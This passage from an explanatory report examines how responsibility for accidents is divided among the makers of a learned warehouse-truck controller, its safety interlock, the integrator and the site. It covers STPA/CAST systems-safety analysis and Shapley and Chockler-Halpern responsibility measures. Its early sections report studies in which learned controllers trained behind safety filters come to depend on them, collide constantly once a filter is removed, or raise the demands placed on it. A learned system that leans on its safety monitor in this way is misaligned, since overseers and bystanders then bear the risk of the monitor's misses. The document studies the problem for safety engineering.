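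Retraining can also change the kind of demand the controller places on the interlock. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, consider a plan to measure the interlock's miss rate once and multiply it by each new controller's rate of dangerous situations. They call this plan "illusory". To test it, they trained a driving network in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saved five versions during training. Each version attempted the same 2,400 trips. The interlock, unchanged throughout, used lidar and conventional software to brake for obstacles. Whenever a trip ended in a crash, the researchers replayed it and let the interlock brake during the last two seconds.

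Between the second version and the fifth, the network's crash rate without the interlock fell from 0.60 to 0.42 per kilometre, averaged over four levels of traffic. But the interlock prevented a smaller share of the remaining crashes. In the lightest traffic, that share fell from 76% to 57%. The crash rate of the complete car rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. Anyone who assumed that the interlock's miss rate had not changed would have predicted 0.107.

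The network had learned to handle many of the situations that the interlock could also handle, and a larger share of the situations it still failed in were ones the interlock couldn't handle either. The simulated car was crude, and Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that such reversals are common. They conclude only that someone making a safety argument cannot assume they won't happen.

The same could happen to the truck. Suppose that in 99 of every 100 demands the person is in plain view, and the interlock never misses these easy demands. In the remaining one, the person is half hidden behind a rack, and the interlock misses one in a hundred of these hard demands. Overall it misses one demand in 10,000, as before. A retrained network now slows down for everyone in plain view, which eliminates the easy demands, but takes corners faster, which doubles the number of hard ones. Total demands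 fall by 98%, from two a day to one every 25 days, which would look like a large improvement, but the expected time to a miss halves from 14 years to seven.

### Training with the interlock switched on

A developer who trains a controller by trial and reward has good reason to keep an interlock running during training, because letting a real truck learn from collisions is expensive and dangerous. But the network's worst commands then have no bad consequences while it learns.

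*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest of these experiments, which trained 880 controllers in simulation and tested them with the interlock on and off. The controllers had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, starting at least 100 metres away and arriving at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The docking interlock enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached. In some runs, the controller also lost reward whenever the interlock intervened. The table gives the share of successful attempts for one training algorithm and one type of interlock, across ten training runs with different random seeds.

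| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with interlock on | Success with interlock off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Hamilton and colleagues asked whether learned controllers come to depend on the interlock, and answered "Sometimes". In two-dimensional docking, controllers trained without a penalty clearly did, and the penalty reduced the dependence without removing it. The pendulum controllers showed no dependence. Even when the task and training method were the same, the random seed affected whether a controller became dependent. A developer therefore cannot rule out dependence by pointing to the training method, and has to test the finished network in simulation with the interlock off.

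*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf et al., 2025) studies action aliasing, which helps to explain this. Suppose a person is standing just inside the truck's braking threshold. The interlock brakes in exactly the same way whether the network commands two metres per second or three. Both commands have the same result and earn the same reward, so nothing in the training data shows that three is worse than two, or that either is bad.

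The effect can be extreme. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained simulated robots to cross a shared space with a safety filter correcting their commands. Robots trained with a standard algorithm collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. If nearly every episode would end in a collision without the filter, the filter faces at least one demand, an occasion when it has to prevent harm, in nearly every episode.

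They then removed the dependence by changing the training. Their network learns only from the corrected commands that the robots carried out. It also trains on invented near-collisions, where it learns to copy what the filter would have done. Robots that sensed only their surroundings then completed 1,800 episodes without the filter and had no collisions. Some versions that could see the whole scene collided in up to 8% of episodes.

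Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far imperfect copying can take a robot into its safety margin, provided the robot responds to speed commands at once. If the network never exceeds the filter's permitted approach speed by more than ν, the robot never intrudes on the margin by more than ν/α, where α sets how quickly the filter lets the robot use up its remaining distance. With an α of 2 per second, as in the truck's correcting filter, a robot that approaches at most 0.1 metres per second too fast would intrude by at most five centimetres.

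Other developers penalise the gap between the proposed command and the corrected one. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that without such a penalty, learning through a filter could stop. The penalty grows as the command moves further from anything the filter would allow, so training can distinguish bad commands from worse ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) adds a similar term so that a four-legged robot needs fewer interventions, though the filter is itself learned.

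Haroon and colleagues say that guaranteeing safety is not the learned part's job, but they still penalise every override during training and publish how often overrides happen. Their network chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and it earns more reward for longer waits. The interlock never had to intervene at any setting with one training algorithm, but a large reward for waiting led to sustained interventions with another. The truck's developer makes the same kind of choice when deciding how much to reward speed.

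### A proof that safety and skill can be separated

A recent theorem seems to support training for performance alone. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment in which the controller learns, so every command there has a safe result. A perfect filter also leaves safe commands unchanged, so anything a safe controller could do without the filter is still possible with it. The best controller in the filtered environment, used with the same filter, must therefore get as much reward as the best controller that is safe by itself. With such a filter, the developer can leave safety out of the reward without losing performance. In experiments on a standard set of simulated tasks, controllers trained with a filter committed no violations during training and finished at least as well as controllers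 trained without one.

*FAITH* (2026) follows this approach with a learned filter and no safety term in the task reward. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend the proof to two competing robots and test it on four-legged robots that race for each other's touchdown line. Both papers report that a controller trained through the filter adapts to its interventions. This is consistent with the 98% collision rate, which was measured after the filter was removed. The theorem applies only if the same filter stays in place, a condition Wu and colleagues stress.

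The theorem also requires a perfect filter, one that blocks every unsafe command and no safe one. It doesn't limit how often the filter intervenes, so a controller can count as optimal even if it constantly proposes dangerous commands, provided the filter replaces them with the best safe ones. With a perfect filter this is harmless, because no dangerous command is carried out. The truck's interlock, however, misses one demand in 10,000, so each dangerous proposal carries a small risk of injury. Oh and colleagues have shown that a developer can ignore safety without losing performance, but not that doing so adds no risk when the filter is imperfect.

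### What the developer still owes

In the earlier example, the truck's demands on its interlock rose to 40 a day. If the interlock misses one after eight months and somebody is hurt, the developer helped to cause the injury. The developer could have penalised interventions or rewarded speed less, and the published experiments made the danger foreseeable. By Porter and colleagues' test, the injury is plausibly attributable to the developer, though the interlock engineer and the integrator may share in it. Whether the developer deserves blame depends on what duties a developer has when somebody else builds the interlock.

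One of the developer's responsibilities is to measure how heavily each new version of the network relies on the interlock, and to tell the integrator. The developer can measure this before release by running the network in a simulated warehouse with and without the interlock. Counting interventions is not enough, because the count includes unnecessary stops, omits cases where the interlock should have intervened but didn't, and can fall while the risk rises, as it did with the half-hidden people. The developer's report should separate easy situations from hard ones and give the number of simulated collisions with the interlock off. It should also state whether the network was trained with an interlock and, if so, which version.

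The developer should also announce retraining before the new network reaches a truck. This duty conflicts with one of the main attractions of interlocks. ASTM says its standard lets manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal change to the approval. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must reassess the controller and the interlock together after every change, which they admit is much more onerous.

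An agreed limit on daily demands would be a workable compromise. The integrator might approve the interlock for up to five demands a day. At one miss per 10,000 demands, that would mean a miss about every five and a half years. A new network that stays within the limit and makes no more hard demands than the old one would need only a short joint test. Any other network would need a full reassessment. This arrangement doesn't work if the developer sends out monthly updates without saying what has changed.

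In return, the integrator owes the developer notice of changes to the interlock. If the interlock engineer responds to the wet-floor accident by raising the threshold from 1.8 metres to 2.8, a network trained with the old threshold may trigger the interlock far more often.

The developer does not have to choose the threshold, test the brakes or keep trucks off mopped floors, and some developers cannot carry out the duties that remain. Someone who publishes a free navigation network may never learn that a truck manufacturer has used it, and a manufacturer who follows the aviation standard may buy a part whose maker discloses nothing. The integrator then has to measure the demands itself, because it chose a part that came without that information. But a developer who knows that the network is going into a truck, and how often it relies on the brakes, has no good reason to withhold that information.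 Whether a component maker also has a defence in court is a separate question.

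## How does systems safety assign responsibility?

The truck's developer and integrator mostly owe each other information. Engineers in systems safety, a field that grew out of American missile and military aircraft programmes in the 1950s, treat such exchanges as part of a machine's safety design. They assign responsibility before any accident, by working out what each part of an organisation must prevent and what it needs to know to prevent it.

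They also use the word "responsibility" for components, so an interlock can have one, although Porter and colleagues would call it a task.

### Accidents without broken parts

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) presents an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident happens because the people and machines that should have enforced a safety constraint did not enforce it adequately, and a broken part is only one possible reason for that. STAMP replaces the traditional approach of looking for a chain of failures, each causing the next.

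*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an accident caused by an interlock. An airliner's software kept the pilots from using the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown, until sensors of wheel load and wheel speed indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. On a very wet runway the wheels slid instead of spinning, so the software blocked the pilots' command and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. No part had failed. The software enforced the constraint that nobody may reverse the thrust in the air, but in doing so it violated another constraint, that the aircraft must be able to stop on the runway.

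In STAMP, the people and machines that keep something safe form a control structure, a hierarchy in which each controller enforces constraints on the level below and receives feedback from it. A controller can be a program, a person, a company or a government agency, and its responsibility is the constraint it must enforce. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) lists four conditions for control, which go back to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the state of what it controls, and a model of what it controls. The truck's human overseer has a goal and a stop button but cannot observe twelve trucks closely enough to control them.

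The model in Ashby's list is the process model, a controller's internal picture of what it controls. Leveson attributes many accidents to a process model that no longer matches reality. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, sensors in its feet picked up the vibration. The onboard computer registered a landing and shut down the engines, as its specification required, while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface. Thomas stresses that every component performed as designed.

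### Analysing the truck before it hurts anyone

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies STAMP to a machine before an accident. The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the commands that could be unsafe and explains what could cause each one.

For the truck, the losses are injury, death and damaged goods. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss in bad conditions. The truck might be too close to a person to stop in time, its load might come loose, or it might move without a command. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing "brake failure" because it is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. An analyst who began with brake failure might never think of the freshly mopped aisle, where the brakes worked and the truck still could not stop. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the truck must always be far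 enough from people to stop in time".

The analyst then divides the constraints among the controllers. In the table, site management means the warehouse company's managers.

| Controller | Constraint it must enforce | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Drive so that the interlock rarely has to act, and keep the truck still when it should be standing | Speed, load, surroundings, and whether the interlock is braking |
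| Interlock | Brake while the truck can still stop in time | Speed, distance to people, and how strongly the brakes really work |
| Site management | Keep brakes, floors and loads within the limits in the manual | Brake measurements, near-miss reports and a log of interventions |
| Integrator | Make sure that network, interlock and truck are safe together, and tell sites what the design assumes | Logs from trucks in use, and notice of changes from suppliers |
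| Regulator | Make integrators and warehouse companies control these hazards | Accident reports and inspections |

The integrator and site management belong side by side in the diagram. Leveson draws one branch for the organisations that develop a system and another for those that operate it, with communication channels between them. Aircraft manufacturers, for example, must tell airlines what operating conditions their safety analysis assumed, and airlines report back on how the aircraft performs. In the truck case, the interlock engineer and the warehouse company have no such channel.

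The feedback column follows from the constraints. Leveson and Thomas ask what information a controller needs to meet its responsibility, and then which signal would supply it. The interlock must brake while the truck can still stop, so it needs a measurement of how quickly the brakes slow the truck. Nothing measured this in the worn-brake accident. Site management received only the mechanic's signature, which showed only that somebody had filled in the sheet. Leveson describes a similar flaw at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator showed operators that a valve had received power, but not whether it had moved.

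After drawing the diagram, the analyst looks for commands that could lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe in four ways, whether it comes from a manager or a machine.

| How a command can be unsafe | The interlock's command to brake | Site management's order closing an aisle to trucks |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The interlock does not brake for a crouching worker | Managers leave an aisle open while its floor is wet |
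| It causes a hazard | The interlock brakes hard under a tall, loose load | Managers divert every truck into an aisle where staff work on foot |
| It comes at the wrong time | The interlock brakes after the truck has left the safe set | Managers close the aisle ten minutes after the cleaner starts |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The interlock releases the brakes on a ramp before anything else holds the truck | Managers reopen the aisle before it is dry |

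The analyst also lists unsafe commands that a safeguard should catch, including the network's command to drive at a person, which the interlock should block. Leveson and Thomas argue that the safeguard may fail when it is needed, and that no engineer would deliberately design a component to give unsafe commands because a backup exists. This conflicts with the view of McDermid and colleagues that frequent triggering of a guardrail is a commercial matter. STPA places a constraint on the network itself, so the network's developer has a duty. But the method covers worst cases regardless of their likelihood, so it treats two demands on the interlock a day the same as forty. The developer and integrator still have to count demands to decide how much effort that duty deserves.

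Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give each unsafe command, or why a safe command might have no effect. This step depends heavily on the analyst's experience. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), Thomas proposes a more formal procedure, partly to help newcomers, who can get stuck here, and partly to help reviewers find gaps. The list of scenarios can still be incomplete, even though Leveson and Thomas call their four kinds of unsafe command provably complete.

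### Two controllers, one set of brakes

The unsafe release on the ramp is a good scenario because two controllers command the same brakes. The interlock uses them in an emergency, and the network uses them to slow for corners and hold the truck on slopes.

Suppose the truck is climbing a loading ramp when a worker steps in front of it. The interlock brakes the truck to a stop. The network has also detected the worker and commands a speed of zero, which cuts the motor. The network has learned to apply the brakes only if the truck moves when it should be standing still. Because the interlock is holding the truck, the speed reading is zero and the network sends no brake command.

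The interlock now checks the network's latest command. According to its formula a stationary truck endangers nobody, so the command passes and the interlock releases the brakes. Nothing is holding the truck any more. It rolls backwards, gaining half a metre per second every second. The wheel sensor cannot register speeds below half a metre per second, so both controllers still receive a reading of zero. Another worker is standing 20 centimetres behind the truck. The truck covers that distance in

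√(2 × 0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.9 seconds

and traps the worker's leg against a parked trolley at about 0.45 metres per second.

Both controllers did what their makers intended. The model developer assumed that the interlock would keep the brakes on until the network took over, while the interlock engineer assumed that a command to stand still would keep the truck still. Either assumption would have been reasonable if the other team had known about it.

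In STPA's terms, the interlock stopped braking too soon, the network did not brake when it needed to, and neither received a signal showing what the other was doing with the brakes. The warehouse company might instead report, less precisely, that the interlock failed because it released the brakes too early. That would point to the interlock engineer and suggest a longer delay before release, but the truck would still roll back after the delay. The integrator is responsible for the missing signal because it decides which data each component receives. It can take on the specific duty of providing a signal that confirms the network is holding the truck, and of making the interlock wait for that signal before releasing the brakes on a slope. An inspector can check whether the signal exists before the next truck leaves the factory.

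The integrator could also avoid the need for a signal. Leveson distinguishes active controls, which have to detect a danger and respond, from passive ones, which work by being there. Old railway signals, for example, had weighted arms that dropped to "stop" if the cable broke. A spring that clamps the truck's brakes whenever the motor is not driving would hold it on the ramp whatever either controller commanded.

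Real accidents have followed the same pattern. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after one crew followed an onboard collision-avoidance system and the other followed a ground controller whose instructions conflicted with it. Leveson notes that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed the same source. In a steelworks, the signal showing transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it. Leveson cites a study of the steel industry which found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred where activities overlapped, although such areas were only a small share of the total.

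Two parallel controllers can still be worth having because, as Leveson and Thomas point out, they can react quickly and independently. That is the reason for giving the truck an interlock. But somebody has to manage the overlap between the two controllers, and neither the network's developer nor the interlock's engineer can do that alone.

### Adding the training process to the diagram

STPA requires an analyst to ask what each controller's process model contains and how it could be wrong. This is easy for the interlock, whose model consists of a distance, a speed and an assumed braking strength. The network has no process model that anyone can read, so the analyst has to infer from its inputs and its behaviour in tests whether it represents "the interlock is holding the brakes".

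Some researchers therefore expand the diagram to include the people who shape the network. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, treat a learned model as an inherently unreliable component and draw data scientists and developers as controllers. In their example, an app that recommends hiking trails, one unsafe action is upgrading the model without thorough analysis. This could happen if data scientists rely on the new version's improvements without checking how it interacts with the rest of the system. Terrosi and colleagues produced such a case in simulation, where a driving network that crashed less by itself made the complete car crash more.

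Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, note that an AI system can be both a controller and something that people control through training, monitoring and company policy. On this view, the truck's diagram needs another box for the model developer, above the network. The developer issues commands by choosing the training data and the reward and by deciding to release a version, and gets feedback from tests and from the logs of trucks in use.

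Adding the new box reveals another cause of the ramp accident. The training data contained no case in which something other than the network stopped the truck on a slope and then released it. The developer could have included such cases only if the integrator had explained how the interlock returns control to the network. STPA records the developer's duty to include these cases and the integrator's duty to explain the interlock.

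Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, examined how much STPA has to change for learned systems. They tried it on a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning system and a text-to-image generator, and found that its main concepts carried over with a few adaptations. They value it partly for creating traceable chains of accountability between a harm and the people who can mitigate it. Their evidence is mostly their own experience with the three analyses, plus feedback from four people who tried an early draft of their guide. This evidence shows that STPA is usable on such systems, but doesn't measure how many hazards it would miss.

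Systems that change themselves during use need a further extension. The truck might measure its own braking and adjust the interlock's threshold, for example. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, treat the part that makes such changes as a controller in its own right, because it can cause a hazard too. They sort changes into four types according to when someone can show that they are safe:

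- Type 0 changes do not affect safety, such as a new layout for the overseer's screen.
- Type I changes choose among settings that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions. If 2.8 metres is enough on the worst floor, the truck may switch freely between 2.8 and 3.5.
- Type II changes choose among settings that are safe only in certain conditions. The truck may use 1.8 metres only while it has evidence that the floor is dry.
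- Type III changes produce settings that nobody could check in advance, such as a newly calculated threshold, so the truck has to assess them while it is running.

Responsibility also depends on the type. In Type I, the engineers who approved the settings are responsible for whether those settings are safe. In Type II, much depends on whoever supplies the evidence about the floor. In Type III, software does the checking, so the people who wrote and approved that software take on the duty. Diemert and Weber also treat the adaptive part's stored knowledge as a shared process model. If the truck wrongly records a floor as dry, every component that reads the record will have the same error.

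Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents, systems that alter their own training, or systems without a single controller. Twelve trucks that learned from one another overnight would fall into at least one of these groups.

Another obstacle is that STPA takes time and safety expertise, which Hong and colleagues report that developers of ordinary software often lack. They used a language model to do much of the listing. For the hiking app, it produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for under two dollars. With human supervision, they merged these into 50, then explored controls for three. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. Somebody still has to decide which of the listed hazards matter.

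### Investigating without looking for a culprit

After an accident, investigators can use the same kind of diagram in a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP). They identify the constraints that the accident violated, examine the physical equipment, and work upwards through the control structure. For each controller, they ask what it should have done, what it did, what information it had and what pressures it faced. Leveson tells them to start by assuming that most people mean well, and to find out why each decision made sense at the time.

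Leveson's example is a chemical plant called Citichem, where water got into a tank holding a chemical that reacts violently with it. Before production started, a maintenance worker had found water in the tank and reported it. The maintenance manager told the worker to make sure the tank was dry. The worker was on a fourteen-hour shift, thought the water was condensation, and had nobody to check the result. The maintenance manager was short of time and staff, and the plant had no way to report such a discovery to someone responsible for investigating it. The operations manager, who did not know about the water, replaced a broken level gauge with one from the spare tank because a new one would take two weeks to arrive.

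An investigator using CAST looks beyond the worker who did not dry the tank to the missing second check, reporting channel and spare part, and asks who should have provided each. An investigator looking for a culprit could stop at the worker.

Under the same analysis, responsibility for the worn-brake accident extends beyond the mechanic. Suppose each truck needs a 40-minute brake test every week. Twelve trucks then need eight hours, but the mechanic has four. Site management saw a full set of signatures and concluded that four hours were enough. The integrator required the test but had no way to learn whether anyone did it, although the truck could have measured its own braking at every stop. The mechanic still signed a false statement, but dismissing the mechanic and changing nothing else would leave the next one with the same impossible schedule.

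Leveson objects to blame mainly because it gets in the way of preventing accidents. Investigators who are looking for someone to blame tend to stop once they find someone. In a review of recent aerospace accidents involving software, Leveson found that most reports blamed someone, usually the operators, and stopped without establishing why those people had made their errors. Leveson also cites research finding that people high in an organisation tend to blame workers, while people lower down tend to blame the organisation.

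Fear of punishment also makes people hide mistakes, and the fear itself can be dangerous. According to Leveson, the driver in Japan's 2005 Fukuchiyama derailment missed a speed reduction before a curve while on the phone trying to avoid being reported for a minor infraction. The driver and 106 passengers died.

Protecting people from punishment can encourage them to report mistakes, as in the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which shields pilots who report their own. But the reports may still be inaccurate. Leveson also cites a NASA study of helicopter incidents in which rule violations were by far the largest category. The study concluded that this might reflect reporters' wish for immunity more than the true share of violations.

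### If everyone contributed, does anyone answer?

*Balancing Accountability and Learning*, a chapter in the accident research book *Behind Human Error*, states the systems view: "The source of accidents is the system, not its component parts." A critic might object that a system cannot apologise, pay or resign. If every level contributed, each can blame the others, and the warehouse company, the integrator and the regulator may all have to do no more than promise to communicate better.

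A 1994 accident gives this objection some support. American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The investigation identified 130 contributing factors, and the military court-martialled one officer, who was acquitted. Leveson concedes that knowing more about an accident makes it harder to find one person or part responsible, though it also makes it easier to find ways to prevent another.

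Leveson replies that the method makes responsibility more specific. In the American intercontinental missile programme of the 1950s, safety was so important that managers made it everyone's job and put no one in charge of it. After many incidents, especially where subsystems met, they learned to put someone in charge. STPA likewise gives every constraint an owner. Leveson also says that setting blame aside increases accountability, because managers who create pressure and designers whose work invites mistakes must answer for their part, as well as the person who made the last mistake. Punishment is still appropriate for gross negligence and disregard for other people's safety, at any level.

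This is a good answer for role responsibility, since after the analysis the integrator can no longer say that the brake signal was somebody else's job. It is less convincing for accountability. Leveson reports that the safety researcher Sidney Dekker proposed defining accountability as responsibility for finding solutions to the design problems behind mistakes. Bovens considers possible consequences essential to accountability, and an integrator asked only to find a solution faces none. STAMP allows for consequences, because Leveson's general diagram places regulators and courts above companies and lists legal penalties among their means of control, but the method depends on those bodies using their powers.

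It also depends on them to decide who was at fault. CAST can establish that the mechanic had half the time the tests required, but it has no standard of care for deciding whether two months of false signatures amount to gross negligence. The argument that blame makes workplaces less safe also doesn't show that nobody deserves blame. Punishing the mechanic could discourage others from reporting worn brakes even if the mechanic deserved it.

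The worker with the broken ankle also needs compensation, which has to come from a particular party. Leveson expects STAMP models to be of little use in lawsuits because they do not assign blame to a specific person or group. For the worn-brake accident, the diagram shows several parties that could have prevented the injury, including the mechanic, site management and the integrator, but it includes no rule for deciding which of them should pay.

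## Can responsibility for one accident be divided by calculation?

When several parties could have prevented an injury, an insurer or a court might want a formula for dividing liability among them. Computer scientists and game theorists have proposed several such formulas. The simplest starting point is the but-for test, under which a factor caused an accident if the accident would not have happened without it.

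The test works badly when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the accident. Suppose the network commands the truck with the 1.6-metre stopping distance to continue at two metres per second towards a worker who is standing still. A cleaner has just mopped the aisle, so the truck now needs 2.6 metres to stop. The distance sensor is also dirty, so the interlock registers the worker at 1.2 metres instead of 1.8. The truck hits the worker at about 1.7 metres per second.

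The dangerous command is a but-for cause, because the truck would have hit nobody if the network had stopped it in time. Neither the wet floor nor the dirty sensor is a but-for cause, because either one without the other would still have led to a collision at about 1.3 metres per second. Whoever neglected the floor or the sensor can therefore argue that the collision would have happened anyway.

The test that Porter and colleagues use avoids this result, because the command combined with either fault is enough to produce a collision, and each fault is a necessary part of that combination. The command and both faults therefore count as causes, but the test doesn't assign any of them a share of the responsibility.

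### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn causation into a matter of degree. They count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on one factor alone. If the smallest such number is *k*, the factor's degree of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1)

and anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

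The truck's command has a degree of responsibility of 1, because nothing else needs to change for the collision to depend on it. The wet floor has a degree of 1/2, because the collision would depend on the floor only if somebody had cleaned the sensor. The dirty sensor has a degree of 1/2 for the same reason.

Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure captures, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility. Designers can also use it to find weak points, because a component whose degree of responsibility for some failure is 1 has no backup.

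The degree of responsibility has a drawback as a way to divide a bill, because the truck's three degrees add up to 2 instead of 1. It also gives the only voter in a 1–0 election the same degree as each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and mention that Halpern was working on an alternative based on the Shapley value.

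### Averaging over every order

Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide what a group achieves together among its members. To apply it to an accident, an analyst starts from a safe situation and adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one factor turns the safe situation into an accident. A factor's share of responsibility is the proportion of orders in which it does so.

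| Order in which the factors are added | Factor that completes the accident |
|---|---|
| Command, wet floor, dirty sensor | Wet floor |
| Command, dirty sensor, wet floor | Dirty sensor |
| Wet floor, command, dirty sensor | Command |
| Dirty sensor, command, wet floor | Command |
| Wet floor, dirty sensor, command | Command |
| Dirty sensor, wet floor, command | Command |

The command completes the accident in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. The wet floor and the dirty sensor have 1/6 each. These shares add up to one, so an insurer could use them to split a $60,000 bill into $40,000, $10,000 and $10,000.

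In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) apply the Shapley value to people who make choices. In one of their examples, a prisoner dies if one guard loads a gun and a second fires it, or if a third guard fires a gun that is already loaded. To save the prisoner, the third guard must hold fire and at least one of the other two must also refrain. The Shapley value therefore gives the third guard 2/3 of the power to prevent the death and the other two 1/6 each.

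Those figures describe the situation before anyone acts. Suppose the first guard loads, the second does not fire, and the third, having seen what both did, fires. The third guard was then the only one who had the power to save the prisoner and knew it, and so has a share of 1. But if the third guard fired only because the first had loaded, the two share the causal responsibility equally. The third guard's share of the same death is thus 2/3, 1 or 1/2, depending on what the calculation measures.

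The methods can also differ on who bears any responsibility at all. Suppose two children throw rocks at a bottle, and the first rock to arrive breaks it. In Chockler and Halpern's preferred model, the child whose rock arrived second has no responsibility. Baier and colleagues hold both children equally responsible. They compare the children to two assassins who shoot the same person at the same time without knowing of each other, and argue that nobody would excuse the one whose bullet was slower.

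### Why the network gets the largest share

Both methods rank the truck's learned controller highest, even though the design gave it no safety duty, because they measure how easily something else could have taken each factor's place. Nothing could have replaced the controller's command, whereas the wet floor and the dirty sensor could each have replaced the other.

The accident also could not have happened without the worker in the aisle. If the worker's presence is counted as a fourth factor, it and the command each have a Shapley share of 5/12, while the floor and the sensor have 1/12 each. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the worker's presence a degree of responsibility of 1. Nobody would conclude that the worker should pay five times as much as whoever left the floor wet, because the worker had every right to stand there. Neither formula includes rights or duties.

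A human overseer who could have pressed the stop button in time would get the same large share of responsibility. Ryan and colleagues warn that an operator can become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for a system's outputs without having created them or understood them well. Calculating the operator's share to two decimal places could make misplaced blame look objective.

The shares can even reward neglect. If the sensor had been clean, the command and the wet floor would have had 1/2 each. Suppose the warehouse company had to clean both the floor and the sensor. If it neglects the sensor as well as the floor, its total share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. This doesn't happen if the calculation divides responsibility between parties instead of faults, because the company then counts once and has 1/2 either way. But somebody has to decide first who the parties are.

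A share of one accident also cannot reflect how often the network relied on the interlock. The developer's main safety duty is to keep the number of demands on the interlock low and to report it, but the command's share is 2/3 whether the network makes two demands a day or forty.

Chockler and Halpern's second measure, the degree of blame, comes closer to capturing this because it includes what people knew. It is the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations they considered possible. Suppose only one rifle in a firing squad of ten is loaded, and nobody knows which. The person who fired the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

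Suppose everyone involved with the truck believes that one dangerous command in 100 coincides with a wet floor and one in 100 with a dirty sensor, independently of each other. The degree of blame for a single dangerous command is then about 0.02, the chance that at least one of the faults is present. A manager who has the aisle mopped mid-shift, knowing that the truck will drive at somebody there before the floor dries, has a degree of blame of 0.995, which reverses the ranking.

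The developer, however, releases a network that issues many commands. If the developer expects it to issue 100 such commands, the chance that at least one leads to a collision is about 87%, and the degree of blame for releasing the network is also about 87%. The developer's blame therefore depends on the expected number of commands, as it should.

To use this measure, someone must still decide whether to judge people by what they knew or by what they should have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effect. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 based on what the doctor knew, but high based on what the doctor should have known. They leave it to lawyers to argue over which applies. The same question about the standard of care arose for the interlock engineer and the worn brakes.

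Other researchers' definitions include more of what people consider when they assign blame. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, refines the definition of causation to consider what is normal. That might help with the truck, where the engineers expected bad commands but not a dirty sensor. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) treats moral responsibility as some combination of causation, blameworthiness and intention, but keeps the three separate because it is not clear how to combine them. Unless they can be combined, no single fraction can express how much moral responsibility someone has.

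### Shares for simulated crashes

In *Who is Responsible?* (2024), Niu, Zhang and colleagues automated the Shapley calculation for crashes between vehicles. Their method starts from a record of what each vehicle did. For each moment before the crash and every possible group of vehicles, it calculates how likely a crash would still have been if that group had acted as safely as possible at that moment while the others did what they really did. To isolate the effect of that moment, it assumes that all vehicles drive as safely as possible afterwards. It then adds up the results for all moments, uses the Shapley value to divide the reduction in risk among the vehicles, and scales the shares to add up to one.

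They tested it on three types of crash described by the US road safety regulator, which they recreated in the CARLA driving simulator.

| Crash | Calculated shares |
|---|---|
| A car hits a stationary pedestrian while a second car drives alongside | First car 1, second car 0 |
| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle, with an SUV also on the road | Car 1/2, motorcycle 1/2, SUV 0 |
| An SUV leaving a petrol station merges into a truck on a highway | SUV 1, truck 0 |

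The first result is what most people would expect. The second is more doubtful, because a traffic court would ask who had right of way, whereas the method uses only the fact that either vehicle could have stopped. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out law and convention.

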